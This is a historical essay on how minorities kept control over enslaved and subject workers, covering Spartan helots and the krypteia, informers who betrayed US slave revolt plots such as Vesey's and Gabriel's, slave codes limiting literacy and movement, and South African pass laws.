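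Even by the lowest estimate, helots outnumbered Spartans by more than two to one. Susan Alcock points out in *Researching the Helots* that the lower estimates make the helots look less menacing, but historians still have to explain how a minority kept control.

### What ancient writers reported

One possible explanation is terror, which is violence intended to frighten people other than its victims. It appeals to rulers who need their workers, because killing a few may keep the rest working.

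The fullest account of how Spartans treated helots is in Plutarch's biography of Lycurgus, Sparta's legendary lawgiver, written around AD 100 (*Plutarch's Lives*, translated 1914). Citing Aristotle, Plutarch reports that the ephors, magistrates who served for one year, declared war on the helots when they took office so that Spartans could kill helots without religious guilt.

Plutarch also describes the krypteia, whose name comes from a Greek word for hiding. From time to time the magistrates sent the most sensible young men into the countryside with daggers and a little food. They hid during the day, and at night they came down to the roads and killed any helot they caught. They often went through the fields too, and killed the strongest and best of the helots working there.

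Other practices were meant to degrade the helots. Plutarch says that Spartans made helots drunk and brought them into the messes to show young men what drunkenness was like, and made them perform ridiculous songs and dances. Myron of Priene, who wrote in the third century BC, adds that helots had to wear dog-skin caps and take a fixed number of blows every year, whether or not they had done anything wrong, so that they would not forget they were slaves. By his account, the Spartans also executed helots who looked too robust for slaves, and fined masters who let their helots grow too strong. Tyrtaeus, by far the earliest of these sources, says that Messenian men and women had to mourn at their masters' funerals.

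Plutarch tells a story about what such treatment could do to people. When a Theban army invaded Laconia in 369 BC, the soldiers asked some captured helots to sing the songs of Sparta's great poets. The helots refused because their masters did not allow it, even though their masters could no longer reach them. The anecdote is secondhand, and Plutarch tells it to illustrate a proverb, so it may not be true.

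Thucydides, who lived through the war between Athens and Sparta, describes the worst single incident. In about 424 BC, the Spartans asked the helots to choose the men among them who had fought best in war, and let them think those men would be freed. More than 2,000 men put on garlands and went around the temples. Soon afterward they all disappeared, and nobody could say how any of them had died.

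In Granovetter's model, a ruler's problem is to find out who would start a revolt. If this happened, the Spartans had solved it, because the boldest helots came forward themselves. The killing was secret, so its main purpose may have been to remove likely leaders rather than to frighten the other helots, but thousands of relatives must have noticed that the men were gone.

### How much of this to believe

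Paul Cartledge (2024), in *Sparta*, takes the evidence for organized violence seriously and suggests that the Spartans may be the only people in history who formally declared war each year on their own state's main workforce. He also cites their alliance treaty with Athens in 421 BC, which had a clause about what would happen if the slave population revolted. The treaty is better evidence than anything in Plutarch because it dates from the time, and both cities displayed the text in major sanctuaries, where any visitor could learn that the Spartans feared a revolt.

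But a government can fear revolt without constantly terrorizing the people it rules. In *Paul Cartledge, Spartan Reflections*, a review of Cartledge's collected essays, Michael Whitby (2002) argues that the killing of the 2,000 helots was an exceptional response to an emergency, the recent Athenian occupation of Pylos on the Messenian coast. Some historians doubt that the massacre happened at all. Whitby also points out that in the mid-sixth century BC the Spartans apparently went to war partly to get more helots, which suggests that they did not yet see them as a threat.

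Selene Psoma's *The Spartan Krypteia Revisited* (2024) rejects the story of helot hunting altogether. The earliest description of the krypteia is in Plato's *Laws*, from the fourth century BC. A Spartan character calls it a very harsh form of training, in which men went barefoot in winter, slept without bedding and wandered the country day and night without servants. He does not mention killing anyone. Only Plutarch and Heraclides Lembos, who compiled summaries of Greek constitutions in the second century BC, describe the hunting of helots. Their accounts are so alike that Psoma thinks Plutarch copied Heraclides.

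Heraclides was careless. He confused two well-known Athenian politicians, and he liked gruesome stories, such as one about a tyrant who castrated ambassadors and made them eat what had been cut off. Psoma also notes that Herodotus and Xenophon never mention the krypteia, though both wrote a good deal about Sparta. She concludes that the krypteia was survival training for a military unit of the same name, which served at Thebes in 379 BC and at the battle of Sellasia in 222 BC.

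This is a good reason not to treat Plutarch's account as established fact, but it doesn't show that the hunting never happened. Plato's speaker is listing hardships that Spartans endured, so he had little reason to mention murder. Heraclides could have picked a gruesome story that was also true. Other historians have tried to reconcile the two accounts, for instance by suggesting that the krypteia began as training and became something worse after a revolt or the loss of Messenia.

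Psoma's last argument is that the Spartans needed helots to farm, quarry and fight, so "killing helots indiscriminately and in large numbers seems inconceivable". That may well be right about large numbers. But if young Spartans had killed fifty helots a year, that would have been fewer than one in a thousand even on Scheidel's lowest estimate of the helot population, and the harvest would hardly have suffered. The argument also depends on the assumption that rulers spare workers they need. If historians reject the reports of killing for that reason, they can't use Sparta as evidence that being needed keeps workers safe.

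Psoma accepts that Aristotle reported the yearly declaration of war, and that the ephors could execute helots without trial. She therefore disagrees with Cartledge more about how often Spartans killed helots than about whether they could do so lawfully.

### What terror leaves unexplained

The Spartans can't have controlled the helots by terror alone, even if everything in Plutarch is true. The plains of eastern Messenia were about 40 kilometers from Sparta, and Pylos was about 70. Citizens had to eat at their mess every evening unless a sacrifice or a hunt delayed them, and many owned several scattered plots. They could sometimes get leave to travel, but Hodkinson concludes that most were in effect absentee landlords of their more distant estates. On those estates, someone else must have decided when to sow and made sure that the master's share arrived.

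Hodkinson compared Sparta with other systems of forced farm labor, including Russian serfdom and slavery in South Carolina, and found that absentee owners usually relied on overseers drawn from the workers. An ancient dictionary of rare words defines *mnoionomoi* as "leaders of the helots". Hodkinson suggests that these were the heads of large helot households, who ran the farming for absent masters and gained some advantage from it. They would then have had a reason to discourage their neighbors from rebelling. This account of co-optation, in which rulers give some of the ruled a stake in the system, is plausible, but it rests on one dictionary entry and a good deal of analogy.

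There is firmer evidence that helots had something to lose. They had families and sold goods privately, and some owned boats. In 223 or 222 BC, when the Spartan king Cleomenes III needed money for a war, 6,000 Laconian helots each paid 500 drachmas for their freedom.

Archaeologists have also found that helots lived differently in the two regions. They found 87 sites from around 500 BC, mostly farmsteads and hamlets, in 70 square kilometers of hill country near Sparta. Some of the people there may have been free, but the land closest to the city almost certainly belonged to citizens. They found only six sites from that period in 40 square kilometers of western Messenia, one of which had well over a thousand inhabitants. Helots close to Sparta were probably scattered where their masters could supervise them. Those in the west lived together in villages, out of their masters' sight, and some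 of them honored local heroes at ancient tombs. Village leaders could keep order for the Spartans, but living in villages also made it much easier for helots to organize a revolt.

The Spartans also recruited several thousand helots into their armies from 424 BC onward, often offering freedom in return. They stationed some of these freed men near the Messenian border, where Hodkinson presumes that they had to catch runaways. Oddly, helots kept volunteering even though 2,000 of their best soldiers had recently vanished. Perhaps the massacre is a myth, or perhaps the helots thought a chance of freedom was worth the risk.

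Spartans also had help against the helots from the perioikoi, free people from the surrounding towns who had no say in Spartan politics but fought in the army. They supplied goods and services as well, and Hodkinson thinks some may have managed estates for wealthy citizens.

### Revolt and conspiracy

In 464 BC a great earthquake struck Sparta, and helots rose against their masters. Plutarch says they devastated the countryside and put the city in extreme danger. According to Thucydides, most of the rebels were descendants of the Messenians whom Sparta had conquered long before. The earthquake may have helped the helots coordinate as well as weakening their masters. Everyone knew at once that it had happened and that others knew too, so nobody had to risk talking to a possible informer to learn that it was time to revolt.

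The revolt did not free Messenia. Plutarch believed that the Spartans' worst cruelties began after it, which would make the terror a response to a rising that had nearly succeeded. But he admired Lycurgus and wanted to clear him of inventing the krypteia, so a later date suited him. Hans van Wees, in *Conquerors and Serfs*, notes that many Messenians fled abroad whenever Sparta put down a revolt. Their masters would have needed to replace them with bought slaves or other dependent workers, which may be why Thucydides wrote that most of the rebels, not all, had Messenian ancestors. The Spartans could make up for some of their losses this way, but they could not have replaced the whole helot population.

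Around 398 BC a man named Kinadon, who was not a full citizen, plotted to overthrow Sparta's rulers. According to Xenophon, he took a possible recruit to the citizens' estates and pointed out the one enemy on each, the master, surrounded by people who might join them. The plotters said that helots, freed helots, inferior Spartans and perioikoi were all on their side, and that none of these people could hide how gladly they would eat the Spartans raw. They would use farming, carpentry and quarrying tools as weapons. But someone informed the ephors, and the plot failed before a revolt could begin.

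Kinadon was trying to recruit a man, so he had reason to exaggerate his support. But if he was even partly right, the helots' hatred was well known, and they lacked a safe way to act on it together. The plot also shows that the Spartans could not take the loyalty of the other groups for granted. A revolt that united helots with perioikoi and poor Spartans would have turned much of the army against the citizens.

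### Messenia goes free and Laconia does not

The Messenians rebelled more than once during roughly three centuries of Spartan rule, but they won their freedom only after a foreign army defeated Sparta's. The Thebans defeated the Spartans at Leuctra in 371 BC, and soon afterward the Theban general Epaminondas invaded Laconia. By 369 Messenia was independent.

The consequences show how much the Spartans had depended on the helots. Nigel Kennell recounts in *Agreste genus* that Sparta lost a third of its territory, more than half of its farmland and most of its helots. Over the next century, more and more citizens could not pay their mess dues and lost their land to richer neighbors. Sparta never recovered its old power, and by about 250 BC perhaps as few as a hundred people owned most of the land.

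In Laconia, helots joined the revolt that followed Leuctra, and many went over to the Thebans. But when the Spartans promised freedom to any helot who would defend the city, more than 6,000 volunteered, so many that the citizens feared them. The revolt then died out, or the Spartans crushed it, and nobody knows what became of the volunteers.

Kennell's explanation is that the Laconian helots, unlike the Messenians, had no shared identity to set them apart from their masters. Orlando Patterson goes further in *Reflections on helotic slavery and freedom*, suggesting that the Laconian helots descended from slaves of many different origins, had never been a people of their own, and were grateful for small improvements in their position. This is a guess about events that left almost no record, and the revolt after Leuctra makes the gratitude hard to believe. Geography might explain much of the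 difference. A mountain range separated the Messenians from Sparta, while the Laconian helots still had the Spartan army beside them after the Thebans went home.

Sparta kept helots for centuries more. Cleomenes let 6,000 helots buy their freedom and armed 2,000 of them to fight the Macedonians at Sellasia, where he lost. Kennell thinks the victors probably did not enslave the freed men again, but helots who could not afford the price went on farming for Spartans. According to the geographer Strabo, the system lasted almost until Roman rule.

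## Informers and the betrayal of planned slave revolts

Kinadon's plot at Sparta failed because somebody told the ephors about it. Planned slave revolts in the United States often failed for the same reason, and American courts and newspapers left much more evidence about who informed and what they got for it. Historians disagree about how much of that evidence to believe.

### Gabriel's plan in Virginia

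Gabriel was a 24-year-old blacksmith who belonged to Thomas Henry Prosser, a planter six miles outside Richmond, the capital of Virginia. He could read and write, and he worked for hire in the city several days a month. *Gabriel's Conspiracy and the Election of 1800* (Egerton, 1990) pieces together his plan for a revolt from trial testimony, letters and newspapers. In the spring of 1800, Gabriel began recruiting other hired-out slaves, especially those who lived away from their owners. The recruiters avoided anyone who was close to an owner or spent most of his time in the countryside.

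Men who hired out their own time could also travel. Sam Byrd Jr. enlisted people in Petersburg and Charlottesville, and boatmen and a mail carrier took messages between towns. By the end of July, people in at least six towns knew of the plan. Several recruiters kept lists of names.

Gabriel still needed more men, so he risked approaching rural slaves. On August 10, after a child's funeral, he invited people to drink at a spring and told them the whole plan. The rebels would gather at a bridge at night. Fifty would set fire to the warehouse district as a diversion, while a hundred men carrying swords made from scythes went with Gabriel to seize guns at the capitol. They would take Governor James Monroe hostage and hold the city until its leaders agreed to free them. Gabriel asked everyone who would join to stand up. When a doubter asked how many men had enlisted, Byrd said 500. Egerton thinks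 he exaggerated to calm people's fears.

They set the attack for Saturday, August 30. That day a huge storm washed away bridges and cut the plantation off from the city, so Gabriel postponed it until the next night. But two enslaved men, Pharaoh and Tom, had already told Mosby Sheppard, a white neighbor of Prosser's, about the plan, and Sheppard rode to warn Monroe. At almost the same time, a slave in Petersburg told his owner. Monroe would probably have had some warning even without the storm.

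Egerton suggests that Pharaoh saw informing as the safest way to gain his freedom. The Library of Virginia attributes the leak to a few nervous slaves. Both explanations could be true, but they are largely guesswork.

The militia began making arrests. Ben Woolfolk, a minor recruit, offered to testify in return for a pardon. He knew little about the plan, but he had seen Byrd's list and could name men on it. Gabriel escaped by boat to Norfolk, where an enslaved man who had known him in Richmond turned him in for the reward. The authorities had promised $300 but paid the man only $50, according to the history blog Executed Today (2010). Egerton counts 27 deaths, including one man who hanged himself in custody. Virginia sold nine others to the lower South.

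In January 1801, Virginia's legislature voted to buy the informers Pharaoh and Tom and set them free. The legislators wrote in *An ACT to purchase Pharoah and Tom* (Encyclopedia Virginia) that "sound policy" called for rewarding such service. They also meant the reward to encourage future informers.

### Camden and Charleston

South Carolina used the same policy. *Foreshadowing Vesey* (Lockley, 2022) describes a plot in the small town of Camden in 1816. Scipio, a skilled mason whose owner, James Chestnut, trusted him with property, reported that people had asked him to join a revolt. Chestnut persuaded him to join the plotters' inner circle and pass on what he learned. Two weeks later, parties of white men simultaneously seized 17 suspects working in the fields. They arrested Scipio too, so that nobody would guess he was the informer.

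The court executed six men. The state paid Chestnut $1,100 for Scipio's freedom and gave Scipio a pension of $50 a year. He went on living on the plantation, secretly free. He had begged Chestnut never to reveal his name, because he believed the other slaves would not let him live there if they knew.

Six years later the authorities in Charleston, the state's main port, announced that they had uncovered a far larger plot. They identified its leader as Denmark Vesey, a carpenter who had bought his freedom with lottery winnings. According to the court, he had spent months recruiting for an attack at midnight on June 16, 1822. The rebels were to seize the arsenals, burn the city, kill the white inhabitants and sail to Haiti, which former slaves had founded.

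The authorities first heard of the planned rising through a recruiting mistake. On May 25 William Paul invited Peter Prioleau, a domestic slave he hardly knew, to join. *Power and Confession* (Spady 2011) explains that Prioleau had made a chance remark about Haiti, which Paul took for sympathy. Prioleau told his owner. Officials arrested Paul and locked him alone in the workhouse, where the city punished slaves. After a week he began to describe a plot.

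On June 14 two more men, George Wilson and Joe LaRoche, told Wilson's owner that a revolt was only days away. They had heard this from Rolla Bennett, who belonged to the governor of South Carolina, Thomas Bennett. Troops and patrols filled the city, and June 16 passed without an attack. Officials arrested Vesey on June 22 and hanged him with five others on July 2. By August they had arrested 131 men, hanged 35, and sentenced more than 30 others to exile. The legislature freed Prioleau and Wilson and gave each $50 a year, as it had done for Scipio. It also tightened the laws on black people, both enslaved and free.

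Wilson and LaRoche belonged to the same Methodist class as Bennett, the man they exposed, and Wilson led it. Bennett was married to LaRoche's former wife, and the two men ate together. Wilson thought that taking part would be a mortal sin. He wept, begged Bennett to give up the plan, and then persuaded LaRoche to go with him to his owner.

LaRoche, who helped to expose the planned revolt, had hesitated. He told the court that he would have joined the rebels if they had marched past his house with his friends among them. In Granovetter's terms, he had a fairly high threshold, meaning that he would have joined a revolt only once it was already large.

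### Why a large plot was likely to leak

Suppose that organizers tell *n* people about a revolt, and that each of them independently has a probability *p* of informing before it starts. The chance that any one person keeps quiet is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one informs is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| People told | Each has a 0.1% chance of informing | Each has a 1% chance | Each has a 5% chance |
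|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | under 1% | 6% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | more than 99% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | more than 99% |

An organizer who told 100 people about a planned revolt would probably be betrayed, even if each had only a 1 in 100 chance of informing. If he told 300, he would have an even chance of keeping the secret only if each person's chance of informing was below about 1 in 430.

The risk of a leak depends on how many people hear of the plan, which is larger than the number who join. Prioleau and Wilson both refused to take part. People who refuse have less reason to protect the plotters, so they are probably more likely to inform. If 100 recruits each have a 1 percent chance of informing, the risk of a leak is 63 percent. Adding five people who refused, each with a 10 percent chance of informing, raises it to 78 percent.

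Real people do not decide independently whether to inform, which can help plotters. In the extreme case, if 100 people will either all keep quiet or all inform, telling all of them is no riskier than telling one. A large plot recruited among relatives and close friends might therefore be much safer than the table indicates.

Rulers could make everyone who knew of a plot more likely to inform by promising freedom to informers, and they had to reward only those who came forward. If such a promise doubled each person's chance of informing from 1 to 2 percent, the risk of a leak among 100 people would rise from 63 to 87 percent.

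An arrest could have a similar effect. Woolfolk got his pardon by giving names, and most of the prisoners who testified in Charleston escaped hanging. Once officials have one plotter in jail, the others know that he can save himself by naming them, and that their own information will be worth less after he talks. Someone who would never have informed for money may then do it to avoid being hanged.

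Many enslaved people also had ties to the households they served. A domestic slave might hate slavery and still not want the family's children to die. Spady shows how such loyalties to white households could defeat even careful recruiting. Charleston's organizers used family connections to reach the countryside, and they wanted LaRoche to recruit on Johns Island because he knew people there. These connections let news travel without white people hearing it. But plotters also wanted to warn the people they loved, and eventually the news reached someone who also felt loyal to white people.

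Doubts about success gave people another reason to inform. Isaac, one of the men executed at Camden, told investigators that he had thought a revolt was a good scheme, but that slaves were too deceitful for it to work. Someone who believes this has little reason to stay silent, because if another person is going to inform anyway, the revolt will fail, and informing first can bring a reward and avoid execution. People who expect betrayal may therefore inform even if everyone in the group would have preferred to fight.

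Organizers tried to overcome these doubts by claiming huge numbers of supporters. A witness in Charleston spoke of a list with 9,000 names. Spady thinks such claims made joining seem less suicidal. That is plausible, but anyone who believed them also had more reason to expect a leak.

Governor Bennett of South Carolina concluded that no extensive conspiracy could mature in the state because some slaves would always betray it out of attachment to white people. He was writing to calm a frightened public, and he did not mention the rewards for informers.

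### Nat Turner's seven men

Nat Turner, an enslaved preacher in Southampton County, Virginia, seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. In a 1971 essay for The New York Review of Books, the historian Eric Foner cites a newspaper report that Turner began his revolt with only seven men. Turner reportedly told them that earlier plotters had confided in several people and that "it always leaked out". If each of the six men other than Turner had a 1 percent chance of giving the plan away, the overall risk was about 6 percent.

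Nobody betrayed Nat Turner's plan, and in August 1831 the rebels killed about sixty white people. But Turner had to do nearly all his recruiting after the killing had started, and only sixty or eighty slaves joined him. Virginia's militia had 100,000 men, at least on paper. At one house, slaves armed by their owner helped fight off the rebels. In the following days, white people massacred scores of slaves in the county.

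Turner kept his plan secret but had few men. Gabriel needed hundreds of men to take a city, and every man he told could betray him. Virginia's rulers could defeat a small revolt by force, so they needed informers mainly against large ones. Large revolts did sometimes begin, such as one Foner mentions in Louisiana in 1811. It involved an estimated 500 slaves, though many may have joined only after it started.

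### Did Vesey's plot exist?

For a long time most historians accepted the Charleston court's account of Vesey's plot, even as they admired the men it had condemned. Richard Wade was an exception, arguing in 1964 that the plot was little more than loose talk. In 2001, Johnson went further in *Denmark Vesey and His Co-Conspirators*, arguing that the court had largely created the conspiracy itself.

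Johnson compared the court's published report with the manuscript record of its sessions. The report describes a trial at which Vesey faced his accusers, but the manuscript has no record of any trial of Vesey, and half of the testimony printed against him was given when he could not have been in the room. The report also leaves out the not-guilty pleas that 45 men entered in July.

Most of the July testimony came from prisoners who were trying to stay alive. Three of them, Monday Gell, Charles Drayton and Perault Strohecker, supplied three-quarters of it. Gell and Drayton were already under sentence of death when officials put them in a cell together to get more names. When at least two of the three testified against a man, the court convicted him 92 percent of the time. None of the three was hanged. Of the 131 men arrested, only 23 testified against others, and the clerk recorded no statement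 from most of those who were hanged.

The court found no store of weapons and no list of recruits. Witnesses disagreed about who the leader was. One said Vesey had given him two dollars to hire a horse and summon men from a plantation he had never visited, but that he had never set out.

Johnson also suggests that the judges were defending their honor. In June a justice of the United States Supreme Court had published a newspaper article that seemed to accuse their court of hysteria, and Governor Bennett had objected privately to its secret hearings. The judges made more than twice as many arrests in July as in June. In Johnson's view, the men they hanged had mostly been discussing the news, including reports from Haiti and rumors that the legislature had freed the slaves.

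Several historians, including Egerton, who had written a biography of Vesey, replied in the January 2002 issue of the *William and Mary Quarterly* (Omohundro Institute, 2002). Egerton and Robert Paquette became Johnson's most persistent critics. According to Lockley's summary, they rely heavily on confessions that condemned men made to Charleston clergymen, and they argue that Governor Bennett doubted the court's methods, and perhaps the size of the plot, but never its existence.

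Egerton argued in his biography that testimony given under duress, or even torture, is not necessarily false. This is true, but historians need some other way to tell which parts to believe. Agreement between witnesses is not enough if they could talk to one another in jail or were answering leading questions. The missing weapons do not settle the matter either, because any real plotters had three weeks between Paul's arrest and Vesey's to get rid of the evidence.

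Spady accepted much of Johnson's criticism and asked what evidence remained without the prisoners' testimony. It came mainly from Wilson and LaRoche, who came forward before anyone had arrested or threatened them. Their stories matched without being identical, and LaRoche's made him look like a possible rebel, which he seems unlikely to have invented. Governor Bennett had hired a lawyer for Rolla Bennett, but the lawyer's four witnesses knew of no grudge that would have led LaRoche to lie. Prioleau had reported a planned uprising two weeks earlier, apparently without any contact with the other two.

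This is good but imperfect evidence that somebody was recruiting for a revolt, because Paul had been in jail for two weeks when Wilson spoke up, and rumors about the arrests were spreading. Wilson may also have hoped for a reward, since an earlier governor had publicly recommended freeing the Camden informer. But Spady's argument doesn't establish that Vesey was the leader or that thousands had joined. Rolla Bennett named Vesey only after his own conviction, when he had a strong reason to say what the court wanted. Spady's argument also doesn't show that most of the men who died were guilty, since four-fifths of them were convicted in July on the kind of testimony that Johnson criticized.

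Lockley defends the court differently, arguing that Charleston's judges were following a precedent rather than panicking. Several of them had sat in the legislature when it dealt with the Camden plot, and one lesson they took from Camden was that they could ignore a defendant's claim of innocence. Judges who believe this can convict innocent people without panicking. The Camden evidence also has gaps. White residents wrote that the condemned men had confessed and gloried in their plan, but the trial records contain no confessions, and four of the six had told investigators that they knew of no plot. Lockley thinks they probably confessed after their trials.

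The evidence for Gabriel's plot seems stronger because informers in Richmond and Petersburg reported it at almost the same time. But even in this case, much of the detail comes from men who were bargaining for their lives.

### False accusations and missing plots

Informers may sometimes have reported plots that did not exist, but even a false accusation could frighten people into obedience. Caesar Smith told the Charleston court that he had often talked about an uprising but had never joined one, and the court hanged him. Anyone who heard of his case would have learned that talking was enough to get a person killed. People who were afraid to talk could not find out who agreed with them, so a court could prevent future revolts even if the plot it punished was imaginary.

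The article that offended Charleston's judges described such a case. Around 1810, a half-drunk militia trumpeter near the Georgia border blew his horn, and cavalrymen mistook it for the signal for a revolt. They whipped a passing slave until he said that a man named Billy owned a horn. They found Billy asleep among his family, and his horn was full of cobwebs. A court had him hanged, although his owner pleaded for a proper hearing.

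Secret hearings made such mistakes harder to catch. The Charleston judges justified holding them by citing the trials that followed an alleged slave plot on the Caribbean island of Antigua in 1736, and trials in New York in 1741.

Owners had a financial reason to object to executions, since the state paid them less for an executed slave than a sale would have brought. This did little to protect the accused in Charleston. Governor Bennett paid for a lawyer and complained about the court's procedures, but the court hanged three of his household slaves on the same day as Vesey.

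The surviving records also make betrayal look more certain than it was. Undiscovered plots that were never carried out left almost no trace. If people in twenty places planned revolts, informers exposed five of the plans, and the other fifteen groups gave up, the court records would describe five plots, all of them betrayed, although three-quarters of the plans had stayed secret. False confessions add to the distortion by putting betrayed plots on record that never existed. Nobody can work out from these cases how likely a recruit was to inform, so the percentages in the table are only illustrations.

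## Limits on reading, movement, assembly and identity

According to the philosopher Seneca, the Roman Senate once considered making slaves dress differently from free people, then saw how dangerous it would be for slaves "to be able to count our numbers". He tells the story in *On Clemency* (Standard Ebooks edition), an essay for the emperor Nero, to support his argument that a ruler who punishes too often shows his people how many criminals there are. He gives no date or details, so the story may be exaggerated. But the senators' reasoning makes sense, because clothing that helped a master spot a runaway in a crowd would also have shown every slave there how many others there were.

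In 1740, slaves in South Carolina outnumbered white people two to one. This must have been obvious to them because of skin color, yet slavery lasted there until 1865. Slaves who knew they were the majority still didn't know who would fight, or when. To find out, they had to write to each other, travel, meet, or at least know whom to trust, and legislators restricted all of these.

South Carolina's colonial assembly passed many of the restrictions in a 1740 act, which Keyser (2020) abridged as *The South Carolina Slave Code, 1740*. About 20 white people and at least 100 slaves had died in the Stono Rebellion the year before.

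### Reading and writing

The act set a fine of £100 for teaching a slave to write or employing one as a scribe. The only reason the legislators gave was that slaves' writing might cause "great inconveniences". The fine for castrating a slave was also £100, and an owner who denied slaves enough food could be fined at most £20.

The act did not forbid teaching slaves to read. Writing probably worried the legislators more because a slave away from home had to carry a written ticket, and anyone who could write could forge one. Slaves who could write could also make plans with people in other towns.

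By the 1830s legislators were worried about reading too. In the winter of 1830–31, North Carolina made it a crime to teach slaves to read or write, though it still allowed arithmetic. A white teacher faced prison or a fine of $100 to $200, and a free black teacher could get up to 39 lashes. NCpedia's *Slave Codes* attributes the harsher laws of this period to Nat Turner's revolt and the rise of abolitionism in the North. North Carolina passed its law months before the revolt, so abolitionism must have mattered more there. Coleman, in an article for History.com, names David Walker, a black New Englander, as one of the abolitionists whom slaveholders feared most. She adds that slaveholders disliked slaves reading the Bible because masters and their clergy could choose which passages illiterate slaves heard, but Turner could find others, in which God supported people who fought injustice.

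Owners did much of the enforcing themselves. Ortiz (2022), in *To Read or Not to Read*, examined 132 testimonies from interviews that a federal project held with former slaves in the 1930s. In 35, somebody had tried to learn to read or write, in 82 nobody had, and the rest were unclear. Nearly all the reasons people gave for not trying involved white hostility. About seven in ten attempts succeeded without a whipping. Those who were whipped had studied alone or with a white child, and none had help from a white adult. The interviewees were remembering events from some seventy years earlier, often from childhood, so these proportions are rough.

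Owners objected to slaves learning to read for different reasons. Hugh Auld, Frederick Douglass's master in Baltimore, warned his wife that if Douglass learned to read he would want to write, and would then be "running away with himself". A mistress who caught a boy with a book told him he looked like a dog wearing a breast pin. Ortiz thinks most objections were like hers, and that owners usually cared less about what slaves might read than about the status reading implied.

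### Passes and patrols

Under the 1740 act, a slave who left the plantation or town without a white companion needed a ticket naming the place the slave could leave and the number of days or hours allowed. Any white person could question a slave on the road, chase and "moderately correct" one who refused to answer, and lawfully kill one who hit back. Slaves could therefore visit people on other plantations only with an owner's permission or at serious risk.

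Colonies also organized patrols, beginning with South Carolina, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Slave Patrols Didn't Just Oppress Enslaved People* (2026), which draws on the historian Sally Hadden's work. A 1696 law, copied from Barbados, required constables to gather white men to catch, whip and jail country slaves who came to town on Sundays. Georgia followed in 1757. Hadden describes groups of up to seven men who rode the roads at night and demanded passes from every slave they met. Each group covered a district of 144 square miles, so many people who slipped out at night probably never saw a patrol.

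*Investigating Patrollers*, Commonplace's review of Hadden's book *Slave Patrols*, reports that most patrollers in two eighteenth-century Virginia counties were neither wealthy nor landless poor. Patrollers watched and listened, since noise from a cabin could give away a gathering. Slaves also listened for patrols, and some tied vines across dark roads to trip the horses. From 1779, patrols in North Carolina had to make a general search every month, and UNCG Libraries' *Slave Patrol* lists reading materials among the things they searched for in slave quarters.

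Many patrollers resented giving up their nights to protect other people's property. In 1825, 83 North Carolinians petitioned their county to stop forcing people who owned no slaves to serve.

### Meetings and churches

The 1740 act called it "absolutely necessary to the safety of this Province" to restrain slaves' meetings, especially on Saturday nights, Sundays and holidays. It required masters to stop slaves from keeping drums, horns or other loud instruments that might "give sign or notice to one another". Any white person could whip a slave found away from home at such times without a ticket or a white companion. A drum could create common knowledge among rebels, as the earthquake had among the helots.

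Church services were harder to forbid, because many masters wanted their slaves to be Christians. In 1832, after Turner's revolt, Virginia barred black people, enslaved or free, from preaching or holding religious meetings, with a penalty of up to 39 lashes. Slaves could still attend services led by white ministers, where they often sat at the back and heard sermons their masters approved of. Many also held their own services in the woods at night. Some turned a pot upside down because they believed it would catch the sound.

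Patrols also broke up parties, sometimes with difficulty. In 1857 a newspaper in Wilmington, North Carolina, described the injuries of four patrollers who had interrupted free black people, slaves and some white people dancing to a fiddle.

### Names, badges and families

Under *The South Carolina Slave Code, 1740*, courts "always presumed" that a black, Native American or mixed-race person was a slave, except for Native Americans at peace with the colony. People who claimed to be free had to prove it in court, through a guardian, and those who failed remained slaves for life. This made it dangerous even for legally free people to travel without papers. But runaways could often pass as free in port towns, where many free black people worked.

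Some governments also used visible markers. In eighteenth-century New York, white residents could arrest a black person who was out at night without a lantern, according to History News Network. Charleston made slaves who worked for hire wear copper badges stamped with a trade, a number and the year. Nazi Germany later made many of its foreign workers wear badges. The Charleston badges would hardly have helped slaves count their masters, since only a small group of slaves with unusual freedom to move around wore them.

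Owners often gave slaves new names. Olaudah Equiano, who later wrote an account of his enslavement, at first refused to answer to the name Gustavus Vassa, and his master hit him for it. New names could make it harder for relatives to find each other after a sale, though it is unclear how often owners intended this. Many slaves kept another name among themselves.

Selling a man's wife or children could punish him and frighten his neighbors, but it also gave him a reason to run away. Ewing, Thornton and Yanochik asked why owners separated families if doing so made escapes more likely. They found that most separations came from public auctions held to divide a dead owner's estate or pay a bankrupt owner's debts, while private sales tended to keep families together. If they are right, slaveholders separated only some families to keep control. The threat of separation may still have kept many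 people obedient, since an owner did not have to carry it out often.

### South Africa's pass laws

South African governments used passes long after slavery ended. In the Cape, slaves who moved between town and country already carried them in 1760 (Savage, 1984, *Pass Laws and the Disorganization and Reorganization of the African Population*). In the nineteenth century new pass laws supplied the gold and diamond mines with cheap labor. From 1952, according to Overcoming Apartheid, every African man over 16 had to carry a "reference book" with his personal details and employment history.

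Savage argues that white South Africans wanted the pass laws to keep the number of Africans in the cities low, for white security, and also to provide plenty of cheap workers, aims that were hard to combine. In 1921 a government commission proposed a compromise of admitting Africans to towns only while their presence was "demanded by the wants of the white population". Under the rules of 1952, most newcomers had 72 hours to look for work. Later, contract workers had to go home after a year at most and apply again.

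These rules gave employers great power over workers. Early pass laws stopped recruited workers from changing jobs or deserting. Under later laws, a worker who quit or lost his job could also lose the right to stay in the city. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, the government worsened workers' outside options. Farmers also benefited. In 1955 a minister told parliament that officials had turned 25,331 Africans away from the industrial area around Johannesburg and placed them on farms.

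| Year | Prosecutions under the pass laws |
|---|---|
| 1916 | 40,400 |
| 1941 | 177,900 |
| 1942–44 (yearly average) | 126,700 |
| 1948 | 214,300 |
| 1959 | 417,700 |
| 1967/8 | 693,700 |
| 1980/1 | 171,400 |

The total from 1916 to 1982 was more than 17.25 million, though it must count many people more than once. At the peak, the authorities prosecuted about 1,900 people a day. Savage treats the figures as orders of magnitude, partly because the minutes of a 1974 meeting show officials planning to "colour" some of them to make them look better.

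Prosecutions fell during the Second World War because the government suspended the controls in many areas to supply booming industry with workers. Jan Smuts, the prime minister, said in 1942 that one "might as well try to sweep the ocean back with a broom". The greater need for labor reduced coercion, at least for a few years. Prosecutions fell again after 1968, partly because new "aid centres" handled many cases without them, but the government still kept people out of cities in other ways, such as building very few houses for them. It also declared many Africans citizens of nominally independent "homelands", which allowed it to deport them as foreigners. In 1981 it deported 3,666 people from Cape Town without a court hearing.

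Many people broke the pass laws anyway. A minister said in 1981 that 85,436 of the 199,600 Africans in greater Cape Town were there illegally. In 1979, Jan Lange calculated that a worker from the Ciskei homeland could more than double his income by working illegally in Pietermaritzburg for three months, even if he spent the other nine months of the year in jail.

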